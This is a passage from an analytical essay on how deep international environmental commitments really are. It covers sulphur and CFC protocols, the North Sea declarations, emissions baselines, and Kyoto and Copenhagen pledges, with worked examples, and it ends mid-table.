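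The base year matters as much as the percentage. A country that has already made its easy cuts wants an early base year or a different kind of rule. Meyer (2014) notes in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology in the talks on cross-border air pollution. It had already installed much of that technology, so it would have met the standard largely by carrying on as before.

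Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, used data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 to try to separate the protocol's effect from the members' reasons for joining. The countries that ratified made significant cuts, but the protocol itself had "no discernible effect on emissions".

A larger study shows how much the answer depends on the correction. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002, 18 of which had joined the protocol. They modelled the yearly change in the logarithm of each country's emissions as

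Δ*Y*ᵢₜ = *g*ᵢ + *y*ₜ + *δD*ᵢₜ + controls + error.

Here *g*ᵢ is country *i*'s long-run growth rate, *y*ₜ captures whatever affected every country in year *t*, and *D*ᵢₜ is 1 if the country was a member while the protocol applied and 0 otherwise. The protocol's annual effect is *δ*, and the controls include national income and population.

The protocol appeared to cut emissions by about 6 percent a year when the analysis left out a term for each country's own growth rate, and by 3.1 percent when it included one. To see whether chance could produce a result this large, Aakvik and Tjøtta invented 1,000 fake protocols, assigned countries to them at random and ran the same analysis on each. They drew the fakes in four ways. The real estimate stood out clearly under one method and less clearly under two others. It did not stand out under the fourth, in which the fake protocols ran for the same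 years as the real one and kept the same members throughout. This method matched the real case most closely. They decided they could not reach a definitive conclusion.

The version that Aakvik and Tjøtta published in 2011 let each country's emissions follow their own curve instead of a constant growth rate, and found no significant effect. The earlier estimate, a cut of 3.1 percent a year, adds up to about 22 percent over the eight years from 1986 to 1993, but its margin of error runs from a cut of about 7 percent a year to a rise of 1 percent. The data are too noisy to show whether the protocol did nothing, as readers often conclude from the 2011 result, or was rather effective.

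### When the effect began

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that the correction, which fits a separate curve to each country's emissions, hid the treaties' effect. If a country's emissions are flat until a treaty makes them fall steadily, its curve will bend downwards to follow the fall. The model attributes only departures from the curve to the treaty, so it misses most of the effect.

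She used synthetic controls instead. For each member, she built a weighted average of non-members whose emissions had followed nearly the same path before the treaty. A synthetic Norway, for example, might be half Australia, a third Japan and the rest New Zealand. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the real country and the synthetic one after the treaty. Her data covered the whole world from 1970 to 2008, so she could also check her results without nearby non-members, which may have copied the members' technology and policies. Such copying would make the treaty look less effective than it was. She left out Germany and the countries in upheaval after the Soviet bloc collapsed.

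Isaksen applied the method to the Helsinki Protocol and two later protocols under the same convention, one on nitrogen oxides and one on volatile organic compounds, which help form smog.

| Protocol | Main target | Emissions below synthetic control after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 (sulphur dioxide) | 30% below 1980 by 1993 | 23% | 22% |
| Sofia, 1988 (nitrogen oxides) | No higher than 1987 by the end of 1994 | 11% | 18% |
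| Geneva, 1991 (volatile organic compounds) | For most members, a 30% cut by 1999 | 15% | 20% |

The Sofia Protocol only required members to return to 1987 levels, but after ten years its estimated effect was close to that of the two protocols with 30 percent targets. This is possible if traffic would otherwise have increased nitrogen oxide emissions while sulphur emissions were falling anyway. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, also found an effect. They applied difference-in-differences to 25 European countries from 1980 to 1996 and estimated that the protocol added about 2.4 percent a year to its members' cuts. The size of the cut written into a treaty is therefore a poor guide to how much effort the treaty requires.

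For sulphur, however, Isaksen's result depends on the year from which she measures the Helsinki Protocol's effect. She counts from 1980, and the whole gap had opened by 1985, when governments signed the protocol. When she counted from 1987, the year it entered into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

Isaksen thinks members cut early because they saw the protocol coming. The 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur, and if governments knew that 1980 would be the base year, early cuts would count towards the target. Ten governments had also pledged a 30 percent cut in a non-binding declaration at Ottawa in March 1984. But Isaksen acknowledges that countries may have been more willing to ratify because their emissions were already falling. Her method can't rule this out, because the synthetic controls match each member's path only up to 1980. A country that switched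 fuels in 1981 for unrelated reasons and later ratified would look like a success for the treaty.

Even if Isaksen is right about anticipation, it would be odd to credit the protocol's binding force. The cuts came while governments were bound only to "endeavour" and were still negotiating a target that was not yet law. She fairly describes her estimate as an effect of the wider framework, but it is much weaker evidence of what a binding 30 percent target adds once negotiations have finished.

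Governments also had a selfish reason to cut sulphur emissions, because doing so cleaned some of their own air. Part of the cut was therefore worth making for the domestic benefit alone, which makes a low baseline more plausible for sulphur than for a pollutant that spreads evenly around the world.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases spread around the world and thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s.

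Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, asked whether countries' cuts in the late 1980s looked like cooperation. If each country makes the cut that suits it best given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium), cuts should in theory rise with national income in nearly a straight line. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern after allowing for differences in how much countries valued the ozone layer. Countries with more political and civil freedom cut more, and latitude may also have mattered. Sandler and Murdoch (1994) had earlier suggested, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

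The test is indirect. The cuts are consistent with countries acting without cooperation, but they might also be consistent with other explanations. For example, if a treaty made every country cut its CFC use by the same percentage, rich countries would make the largest cuts in tonnes because they used the most to begin with.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of Murdoch and Sandler's emissions figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the data. These estimates overstated the cuts relative to what countries reported to the United Nations, and seemed to create a false link between cuts and income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported data, he rejected the straight-line relationship.

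Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers could respond only to the information they had, which was the original dataset. This is a reasonable defence of using those figures to represent what governments believed about one another. It is a weaker defence of using them to measure a government's own cuts, since that measure should reflect what the government actually did.

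The early CFC cuts that Downs and colleagues took as a sign of a shallow treaty may have been made in anticipation of the treaty, and the same may be true of the sulphur cuts. But anticipation can also lead governments and firms to pollute more. If a treaty will set limits as a share of past production, a producer gains by having produced more in the past. A country that raises its output from 100 to 110 before the base year can produce 55 after a 50 percent cut, instead of 50.

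Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for this behaviour. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 1974, when scientists first warned about the ozone layer, to 1982. From 1983, with negotiations under way, it grew by about 6 percent a year. They then estimated how much producers in the United States and elsewhere, mainly Europe and Japan, responded to each other's output.

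Before the warning, each extra tonne of American CFC production was associated with 1.06 extra tonnes elsewhere. By 1983–87 this had risen to 1.78 tonnes, while the American response to each extra tonne produced elsewhere had fallen from 0.84 tonnes to 0.58. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that strategic behaviour added about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs before the treaty, or roughly 1 percent of all CFCs ever made.

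This evidence is suggestive at best, since it rests on thirty years of figures for two producers, one of them a group of countries. Foreign firms may also have been taking over markets that American firms left after the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But the evidence is enough to show that nobody can assume anticipation leads to early cuts.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler by looking much further ahead. Using data from about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, before the protocol took effect, they estimated that CFC production rose with income up to about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars, then fell. Most of the world was far poorer than that, so they projected that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the protocol.

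The projection assumes that poor countries would have followed the same curve as they grew richer. Longden (2014) found no such curve once he accounted for governments' policy efforts, and argued that successful cuts had come from those efforts. If so, rising income alone would not have brought production down, but we also can't use the curve to estimate what production would have been without a treaty.

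The two conclusions can be reconciled because the studies cover different periods and countries. Murdoch and Sandler studied the first few years, when the countries making large cuts were mostly rich ones with their own reasons to act. Swanson and Mason studied half a century in which most of the growth would have come from poor countries. The same treaty could have almost no depth for the United States in 1989 but a great deal for India in 2010.

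The Montreal Protocol's requirements also became stricter. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000, rather than halve them, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996. The depth of the protocol's later commitments therefore can't be judged from the 1987 text. Chayes and Chayes had argued that a loose agreement could develop into a more serious one, and the Montreal Protocol is probably the best example.

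But the baseline was falling at the same time. In January 1988, companies showed CFC substitutes at a trade fair in Washington, and two months later Du Pont, one of the largest CFC producers, announced that it would stop making them. By 1990, a complete phase-out required less of industrial countries than it would have in 1987. The credit the protocol deserves for this depends on whether firms would have developed substitutes as quickly without the prospect of limits.

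### Do treaties constrain their members or select them?

The clearest argument about selection is about international payments rather than pollution. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which forbids them to restrict payments for ordinary international trade or to run several exchange rates at once without the Fund's approval. A country either accepts the article or doesn't, and the Fund records each year whether the country has restrictions. This case is much simpler than sulphur, where researchers disagree about the data and the starting date as well as the method.

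In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that had not. She concluded that the legal commitment affected their conduct, because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors and other governments.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same case to argue that the treaty mostly picks out countries that are already willing to comply. The Fund's staff encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. Suppose 10 percent of countries that accept it have restrictions, compared with 50 percent of the others, a gap of 40 points. If only 15 percent of the accepting countries would have had restrictions without the commitment, it changed the conduct of just 5 percent of them.

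Researchers can adjust for a country's income or reserves, but they can't observe how determined its finance minister is to keep the economy open. Von Stein therefore used a model that estimates this determination from the decision to join, and found that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) objected that von Stein's model depends on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed. They compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, judging by their observed characteristics, and still found an effect. They also argued that a treaty can both select its members and constrain them.

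Neither method is decisive. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and a model of hidden willingness depends on assumptions about something nobody can observe. But the last point from Simmons and Hopkins is right, and it matters for depth. A government that accepts Article VIII when it has no restrictions and wants none gives up nothing that year. If a currency crisis later makes restrictions tempting, the same promise becomes deep. Some governments may even join for this reason. Simmons pointed out in her earlier review that governments can use international agreements to impose limits that domestic politics would not otherwise sustain.

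Power stations are unlikely to stop using scrubbers they have installed, or to reopen after closing. A country that had already cut its sulphur emissions by 30 percent therefore had less need to promise to keep them down.

### Binding conventions and non-binding declarations on the North Sea

All the pollution treaties above are binding, so comparing their members with non-members can't show whether a non-binding agreement would have done as well. The countries around the North Sea used both binding and non-binding agreements for the same waters. The binding ones were the Oslo Convention of 1972, which regulated dumping from ships, and the Paris Convention of 1974, which covered pollution from land. Each had its own commission, but for more than a decade officials mostly agreed on modest rules for one substance at a time.

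In 1984 the environment ministers of the North Sea countries began holding conferences and issuing declarations with no legal force. In London in 1987, they promised to cut the dangerous substances entering the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. They promised the same cut for nitrogen and phosphorus wherever these were likely to cause pollution. In The Hague in 1990, they raised the target to 70 percent for mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins. Britain, which had long defended dumping sewage sludge at sea, promised to stop by the end of 1998 and did so.

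By 1995 most of the countries had roughly halved their phosphorus pollution, largely by changing detergents and treating sewage. Nitrogen, which comes mainly from farms, fell much less, and nearly every country missed the nitrogen target. The pattern is almost the reverse of Helsinki's, where every country complied but researchers struggle to find an effect. Meyer argues that governments sometimes accept commitments they expect to miss at first to put pressure on themselves or their successors.

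The political scientist Jon Birger Skjærseth recounts the history of the North Sea pollution agreements in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a collection of case studies edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff. The ministers at the North Sea conferences had the authority to make large promises, and because their declarations were not legally binding, they could set clear targets before they knew exactly how to meet them. They also had to report their progress to each other at the next conference, in front of the press. In Raustiala's terms, the declarations were weak in legality, but their substance was demanding and their structure fairly strong.

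The editors found a similar pattern in several of their other cases. Governments usually complied with binding commitments, often because they had accepted only those they knew they could meet. Non-binding agreements were often more ambitious and did more to change conduct, especially when governments were unsure how to deliver what they had promised. For example, in 1989 governments and United Nations agencies set up a voluntary system that let countries refuse imports of dangerous chemicals and pesticides. They ran it for several years and learned which procedures worked before turning it into a binding treaty in 1998.

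Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff thought binding and nonbinding agreements often worked best together, and the North Sea is an example. In 1991 the European Community passed binding directives on sewage treatment and on nitrates from farms, which covered much of what its members had promised in the declarations. The directives may therefore have contributed as much as the pledges to some of the later cuts, although the pledges may have helped bring the directives about.

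Timing also complicates the comparison, because the declarations came more than ten years after the conventions, when voters cared more about the environment. In 1988 a huge bloom of algae spread along the Scandinavian coast and thousands of North Sea seals died in an epidemic. Ministers negotiating a binding treaty that year might have accepted deep cuts too. Raustiala also helped edit the book seven years before he published his theory that governments promise more in pledges, so the North Sea case, though it fits the theory well, is not an independent test of it.

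### What regressions and case studies can each show

Regressions are good at identifying when a change attributed to a treaty was happening anyway. Even a detailed account of the negotiations in Helsinki would not show whether non-members were cutting sulphur just as fast. Regressions can also estimate the difference between members and non-members, with a margin of error. But the estimate can depend heavily on how they allow for each country's own trend, which Isaksen considers the main reason her sulphur results differ from earlier ones. Regressions also usually reduce a treaty to a variable that is 0 before some date and 1 afterwards, and the choice of date strongly affects the results for sulphur.

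A case study can show when a ministry decided to fit scrubbers to its power stations, who proposed it, and whether anyone mentioned the treaty. Isaksen's estimate is about right if most members of the Helsinki Protocol made such decisions between 1980 and 1985 because of the talks, but much too high if they made them to save oil. A case study can't show what would have happened in the North Sea without its conferences, and researchers usually choose a case because something interesting happened there.

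The sulphur studies and the North Sea history both suggest that much of the change came before the relevant rule was binding, whether because governments were preparing for it or because they had already decided to act. In both, the record of met and missed targets gives a misleading picture of what changed. Neither offers much support for ranking agreements by their legal form, since a vague convention, a precise protocol and a ministers' declaration each plausibly caused some of the cuts.

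## How business-as-usual baselines for emissions are built

Researchers worked out the baselines for sulphur and CFCs years after governments had signed the treaties, but a climate pledge often comes with its own baseline. The government promises to emit, say, 20 percent less than it would under business as usual, and publishes its own projection of business-as-usual emissions. How much the country may emit therefore depends on the projection as well as the percentage. Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook* lists Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye as G20 members whose 2030 pledges take this form.

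### The steps of a projection

A simple way to project emissions is to split them into four factors, using a formula called the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × (output ÷ population) × (energy ÷ output) × (emissions ÷ energy).

The third factor is energy intensity and the fourth is carbon intensity. The formula is true by definition, because everything on the right-hand side cancels except emissions. Modellers can therefore disagree only about how each factor will change.

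An energy ministry projecting its country's emissions first chooses a base year, where measured emissions end and the projection begins. This year can differ from the one a target is measured against, which was 1980 in the Helsinki Protocol. Clapp and Prag (2012) warn in *Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy* that a single year can be unrepresentative. A mild winter lowers emissions, while a dry year raises them if fossil fuels have to replace hydropower. If emissions in the base year were 5 percent above their usual level, a simple projection will be 5 percent too high in every later year.

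The ministry then assumes that the population will grow by 1 percent a year and output per person by 5 percent. Output is usually the most important assumption, according to the Danish Energy Agency, OECD and UNEP Risø Centre's *National Greenhouse Gas Emissions Baseline Scenarios* (2013), which compares practice in ten developing countries. Several of these countries used the government's growth target. The Brazilian contributors wrote that "governments must be optimistic about this", and that growth forecasts were the main reason their baseline differed from independent ones. Ethiopia's government assumed growth of 11 percent a year, but its modellers used 8 percent, close to outside forecasts. Over ten years, an economy grows to 2.8 times its original size at 11 percent a year and 2.2 times at 8 percent.

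The ministry then projects that energy intensity will fall by 1.5 percent a year as firms replace old equipment, and that carbon intensity will fall by 0.5 percent a year as cleaner fuels spread. Carbon intensity can also rise in a baseline. For example, Brazil's modellers thought new dams would be hard to build, so they assumed that natural gas would meet the growth in electricity demand once the dams under construction were finished.

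Multiplying the four growth factors gives 1.01 × 1.05 × 0.985 × 0.995, or about 1.04. Emissions therefore grow by about 4 percent a year and reach 148 after ten years.

The ministry must also choose a cut-off date, after which it ignores new policies, and decide how long to assume the effects of existing ones will last. One South African projection included energy efficiency and renewable energy measures up to the end of their current phases in 2013 and 2015 but assumed no further effects after that. Official American projections assumed that tax credits for renewable energy would expire on schedule, even when observers expected a similar measure to replace them. Such assumptions tend to raise the baseline, because governments often renew policies that are about to expire.

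Real models are more detailed than this, and their results can differ widely. Clapp and Prag report that several institutions' projections of Mexico's emissions varied by more than 60 percent for 2020 and more than 80 percent for 2030, partly because they covered different gases. India's government commissioned five baselines, which also varied significantly, and officially adopted none of them.

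### No policy, current policies or a frozen year

A no-policy baseline leaves out the effects of all climate policies, even existing ones. A current-policies baseline includes the effects of policies the government had adopted by a cut-off date. The simplest of the three methods uses emissions in a single past year, such as 1990 or 2005, as the baseline for every later year.

A government's "business as usual" baseline may or may not include existing climate policies. Wartmann, Sheldon and Watterson write in *Projections of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Removals* (2021) that the phrase commonly means no climate policy beyond what already exists, and Costa Rica has used it that way. But South Africa projected emissions both without climate policies and with current ones, and its government made the no-policy projection its official baseline.

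A no-policy baseline is usually too high for measuring depth, because it credits the pledge with policies the government had already adopted for other reasons. A current-policies baseline from just before the pledge is more accurate, but it can also be too high, since governments sometimes pass new climate laws without a pledge. A baseline fixed at a past year's emissions is hard to manipulate once those emissions have been measured, but it doesn't account for growth and can be far too high for a country whose economy has since collapsed. This is how some countries came to hold surplus emission allowances under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

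### Converting a pledge into depth

For an emissions pledge, *b* is the baseline emissions in the target year, *r* is the pledged emissions in that year, and the depth is *b* − *r*, as before. Governments state their pledges in different forms, so an assessor first has to convert each one into *r*.

An absolute pledge either states *r* directly or gives a percentage below a historical year, so a promise to emit 10 percent less than in a year when emissions were 100 makes *r* 90. An intensity pledge, the type China and India made for 2030, limits emissions per unit of output. If emissions per unit of output are now *k*, a promise to cut them by a share *p* means that

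*r* = (1 − *p*) × *k* × output in the target year.

A below-baseline pledge applies the percentage to the government's own projection, *B*, so that *r* = (1 − *p*) × *B*.

The ministry projected emissions of 148, so a pledge of 20 percent below business as usual allows 118.4, which is 29.6 below the projection. But suppose output per person would have grown by 3 percent a year instead of 5. Emissions would then have grown by about 2 percent a year and reached 121.9 without the pledge. The pledge's depth is therefore 3.5, a real cut of about 3 percent. If emissions would have grown by less than 1.7 percent a year, the pledge has no depth.

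The table shows how different rates of economic growth affect three versions of a 20 percent pledge. In each column, emissions without the pledge grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly than output.

| | Output grows 3% a year | Output grows 4% a year | Output grows 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline after ten years | 110.5 | 121.9 | 148.0 |
| Depth of 20% below the original projection of 148 | 0 | 3.5 | 29.6 |
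| Depth of a 20% cut in emissions per unit of output | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Depth of 20% below a projection corrected for actual growth | 22.1 | 24.4 | 29.6 |

A pledge measured from a fixed projection is equivalent to an absolute limit of 118.4, so its depth depends heavily on growth. The depth of the intensity pledge changes much less, because the limit and the true baseline both rise with output. But the intensity pledge is shallow in every case, since emissions per unit of output would have fallen by about 18 percent anyway. A government can therefore make an intensity pledge look deeper than it is by underestimating how fast emissions per unit of output would fall without the pledge.

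### Why governments gain from a high baseline

A government that sets its own baseline can loosen its pledge without changing the percentage it announces. Under a 20 percent pledge, every 10 tonnes added to the baseline allow 8 more tonnes of emissions, and if the baseline is 25 percent too high, the pledge requires no cut from the emissions that would have occurred anyway. A high baseline also makes the same limit sound more ambitious. For example, a limit of 118.4 million tonnes is about 3 percent below a realistic baseline of 122 million tonnes, but 20 percent below an inflated baseline of 148 million.

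A baseline can be too high without anyone intending to mislead. A finance ministry may publish an optimistic growth target to encourage investment, and the climate modellers may have to use it. But governments that benefit from a high baseline have little reason to look for such errors. The Danish Energy Agency, OECD and UNEP Risø Centre found that few of the ten countries in their study had tested how sensitive their baselines were to the assumptions, and suggested that political pressure for a particular result may be one reason. Brazil's contributors said they had carried out no formal tests "for political reasons".

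In 2015, South Korea pledged to emit 37 percent less than business as usual by 2030, a target it has since replaced with an absolute one. Grant and Milnes warned at the time, in *South Korea's INDC*, that countries were setting baselines that made their pledges look more ambitious. In the same period, the University of Melbourne Climate College's *Facts4COP21* compared governments' baselines with projections that used recent emissions data and growth rates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It found that Indonesia's baseline might be too high by as much as 889 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, Türkiye's by as much as 752 million, and Paraguay's by as much as 300 percent.

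These are upper estimates, and the one for Türkiye is hard to believe. The country's baseline for 2030 was about 1,180 million tonnes, so removing 752 million would leave less than it was already emitting in 2018. But a later study with a different method, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma's *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions* (2024), also found the baselines of Indonesia and Türkiye too high. It projected emissions for 173 economies from past trends and shared assumptions about population and output. The official 2030 baselines of Indonesia, Iran and Türkiye were each more than 50 percent above its median projection.

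If a country's baseline is 50 percent too high, it has to pledge a cut of more than a third before the pledge has any depth. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma conclude that all three countries might do better than their unconditional pledges without substantial change in policy or technology. They say that their projections are not forecasts of the most likely future, and that the true uncertainty is larger than their margins of error. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the official baselines are high, but weaker evidence of how high they are.

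Pakistan's business-as-usual baseline has emissions rising by 227 percent between 2018 and 2030, or about 10 percent a year, according to Climate Analytics' *Data references for analysis based on the IPCC 6th Assessment Report*. The unconditional part of Pakistan's pledge, to keep emissions 15 percent below that 2030 level, would still let them nearly triple. The government appears to have kept the same projection when it updated its 2016 pledge in 2021.

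Türkiye lowered its baseline between its 2030 and 2035 pledges. The 2030 pledge was 41 percent below business as usual, for a limit of 695 million tonnes. This implies a baseline of 1,178 million tonnes, though a report by Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change gives 1,215 million. The Directorate's *Türkiye Submits Its Second Nationally Determined Contribution to the United Nations* (2025) gives the 2035 pledge as 466 million tonnes below the reference scenario, for a limit of 643 million. The new baseline is therefore 1,109 million tonnes, lower than the old one even though it applies five years later. The percentage cut rose only from 41 to 42 percent, but the limit fell by 52 million tonnes.

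The new limit is still 31 percent above Türkiye's 2023 emissions, according to CGS (2026), a research centre at the University of Maryland. But emissions might have risen further without the pledge. In Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma's median projection, Türkiye's emissions, excluding land use, grow from about 600 million tonnes in 2018 to 1,300 million in 2050. At a steady rate of growth, they would be around 900 million in 2035. Climate Action Tracker puts the pledge's limit at 694 million on the same basis. The pledge may therefore require Türkiye to emit less than it otherwise would, even if its official baseline is too high.

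### What governments are asked to disclose

An outsider needs to know what went into a baseline to correct it. In the worked example, the ministry's baseline of 148 assumed 5 percent growth in output per person. An outsider who knew this could use 3 percent instead and find the true baseline of about 122.

When Clapp and Prag wrote for the OECD and the International Energy Agency in 2012, there was no standard international guidance on how to set a national baseline. They proposed that governments state their base year, the gases and sectors covered, the model used and the date after which they assume no new policies. They also wanted governments to say whether they assume that existing policies stop having further effects after that date or continue to spread. Under their proposal, countries with more resources would also compare their growth forecasts with international ones, show results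 for several growth rates and accept an outside review. Clapp and Prag note that more detailed guidance makes baselines easier to understand but not necessarily better.

Under United Nations guidelines from 1999, developed countries label their projections "without measures", "with measures" or "with additional measures", which includes planned policies. But the guidelines give no examples of which policies belong in each category, so two countries can use the same label differently. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules extended the duty to publish projections to all countries, with first reports due by the end of 2024, though Wartmann and colleagues explain that developing countries with limited capacity are only encouraged to comply. Türkiye, for instance, left the sectoral breakdown of its 2035 pledge to a later report, according to Enerdata's *Türkiye's NDC aims to cut GHG emissions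 by 466 MtCO2eq by 2035*.

Disclosure also has to cover revisions to the baseline. If the invented government raised its projection from 148 to 160 and kept its 20 percent pledge, its limit would rise from 118.4 to 128. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015) notes that Mexico measured its 2020 and 2030 pledges from different baselines. The percentages in those pledges therefore aren't directly comparable.

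The decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement requires governments to use consistent methods, "including on baselines", when they announce a pledge and when they carry it out. Öko-Institut's *Accounting for baseline targets* (2018) calls this a useful principle that is not yet clear enough to apply, and warns against counting a change of method as a cut in emissions. Some revisions should still be allowed, because a projection made before a long recession soon becomes useless. Clapp and Prag suggest updating baselines on a regular schedule, or whenever growth differs from the forecast by more than a set percentage.

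### The moving baseline

Updating a current-policies baseline after a pledge has started to work makes the pledge look shallower than it was. Suppose a country would emit 121.9 without a pledge and promises to emit no more than 97.5, a depth of 24.4. To keep its promise, it introduces a carbon tax and starts closing coal plants. Three years later, an analyst projects its emissions from current policies and gets 100. Measured against this new baseline, the pledge has a depth of only 2.5. If the government then passes enough laws to meet the pledge in full, the next update reduces the measured depth to zero, even though the pledge lowered projected emissions by 24.4.

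An analyst can keep the results of a pledge out of its baseline by setting the cut-off date for historical data before the pledge. Chile started its projection in 2007, the year it began taking early action to reduce emissions, so the results of that action did not enter the historical data. Brazil wrote its baseline into a climate law in 2010. But a baseline that nobody updates can make a pledge look deeper than it was. If solar panels become much cheaper than the modellers expected, emissions will fall below the old projection for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

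The best approach is to update growth, fuel prices and technology costs but leave out any policy that the pledge caused. It can be hard to tell which policies those are. A government may have introduced its carbon tax to keep its promise, to raise revenue, or both. Even a cut-off date just before the pledge may be too late if the government acted in anticipation, as some may have done before the Helsinki Protocol. Measuring an AI developer's safety pledge against its current practice raises the same difficulty.

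A range often reflects the uncertainty in a baseline better than a single figure. Suppose that, after correcting for actual growth and prices, the country in the last example would emit 130 with no climate policies and 100 with all its current ones. If it would have adopted some of those policies even without the pledge, its true baseline lies between the two, and the pledge to emit 97.5 has a depth between 2.5 and 32.5. To narrow the range, an analyst would need evidence about particular policies, such as whether ministers had drafted the carbon tax before they made the pledge.

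## Climate pledges under binding and non-binding agreements

Governments have tried three legal forms for their emissions targets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made targets binding, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 left them voluntary. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target but imposes binding duties to set, explain and report on it. Several large emitters made promises under all three, and comparing those promises gives a rough test of whether governments promise less when their promises are legally binding.

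### Kyoto's targets and the 1990 base year

The Kyoto Protocol capped developed countries' average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at a percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The fifteen members of the European Union had to cut emissions by 8 percent between them, the United States by 7 percent, and Japan and Canada by 6 percent. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at or below their 1990 levels, and developing countries had no limits. Each country with a limit received a matching number of emission allowances, and could sell any it didn't need or buy more from others.

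The Kyoto Protocol's compliance system was strict for an environmental treaty. If a country emitted more than its allowances covered, an enforcement branch could make it repay the excess in the next period with 30 percent added, write a plan for catching up and stop selling allowances. The branch suspended several countries, including Greece and Ukraine, from trading because of faults in how they measured or reported their emissions. But a country could avoid the main penalty, the repayment, by not accepting a target for the next period. Canada, whose 2011 emissions were nearly a fifth above their 1990 level, gave a year's notice of withdrawal that December, as the protocol allowed.

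For Russia and Ukraine, the Kyoto Protocol's 1990 base year mattered more than its penalties. By 1997 the Soviet collapse had already cut Russia's emissions by more than a third from their 1990 level, and Ukraine's by roughly half. Russia's emissions would have had to grow by more than 50 percent in about a dozen years before its target constrained them. The two countries' limits were therefore very likely to have no depth, though this was not certain. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakićenović and Victor, 2001) found that the size of their surplus depended heavily on how quickly their economies recovered and what fuels they used.

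The Kyoto Protocol appeared to require a very deep emissions cut from the United States. In *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* (1998), the US Energy Information Administration projected that, without the protocol, carbon emissions from energy would be about 33 percent above their 1990 level by 2010. The protocol's limit was 7 percent below the 1990 level, which meant a cut of about 30 percent from the projected level. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the country never ratified the protocol.

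Trading let Russia's surplus make other countries' targets shallower too. Suppose country A would emit 120 and has a limit of 100, while country B would emit 60 and also has a limit of 100. Without trading, A has to cut 20. With trading, A can buy 20 of B's 40 spare allowances and neither country has to change anything. If *b*ᵢ is each country's baseline and *r*ᵢ its limit, the depth of the whole agreement falls from

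Σ max(0, *b*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) to max(0, Σ*b*ᵢ − Σ*r*ᵢ).

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Only nine emitted more than their targets and needed to buy allowances or credits. Together, the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than their limits allowed. Shishlov and colleagues put the surplus from the former Eastern bloc at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. They estimate that the group would still have complied if the United States and Canada had taken part without making extra cuts.

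Studies disagree about whether the Kyoto Protocol reduced its members' emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, used a version of the synthetic control method to estimate that members' emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Almer and Winkler (2017) also used synthetic controls but found very little evidence of an effect. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated a 7 percent cut in domestic emissions, but found that members replaced those emissions with imports and left their total carbon footprint unchanged.

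Governments later added a correction for shallow targets in the Doha Amendment of 2012, which set targets for 2013 to 2020. If a country's new limit exceeded its average emissions in 2008–2010, it lost the difference. The rule replaced the 1990 baseline with a more recent one, but only for countries that accepted a new target, which Russia and Japan did not.

### Copenhagen's voluntary pledges

The Copenhagen conference failed to produce a treaty. A group of leaders wrote a short accord, a few other governments objected, and the full conference only "took note" of it. Countries then sent in their own pledges for 2020, in whatever form they liked. China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto, promised to reduce emissions per unit of output.

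UNEP's first *Emissions Gap Report* (2010) estimated what the pledges would achieve. It projected that the world would emit 56 billion tonnes in 2020 under business as usual. For a likely chance of keeping warming below 2°C, emissions that year should be about 44 billion tonnes. Some pledges depended on what other countries did. Under lenient accounting rules, countries could count surplus Kyoto allowances and generous forest credits toward their pledges.

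| Pledges and accounting rules | Emissions in 2020 (billion tonnes) | Below business as usual | Above the 2°C level |
|---|---|---|---|
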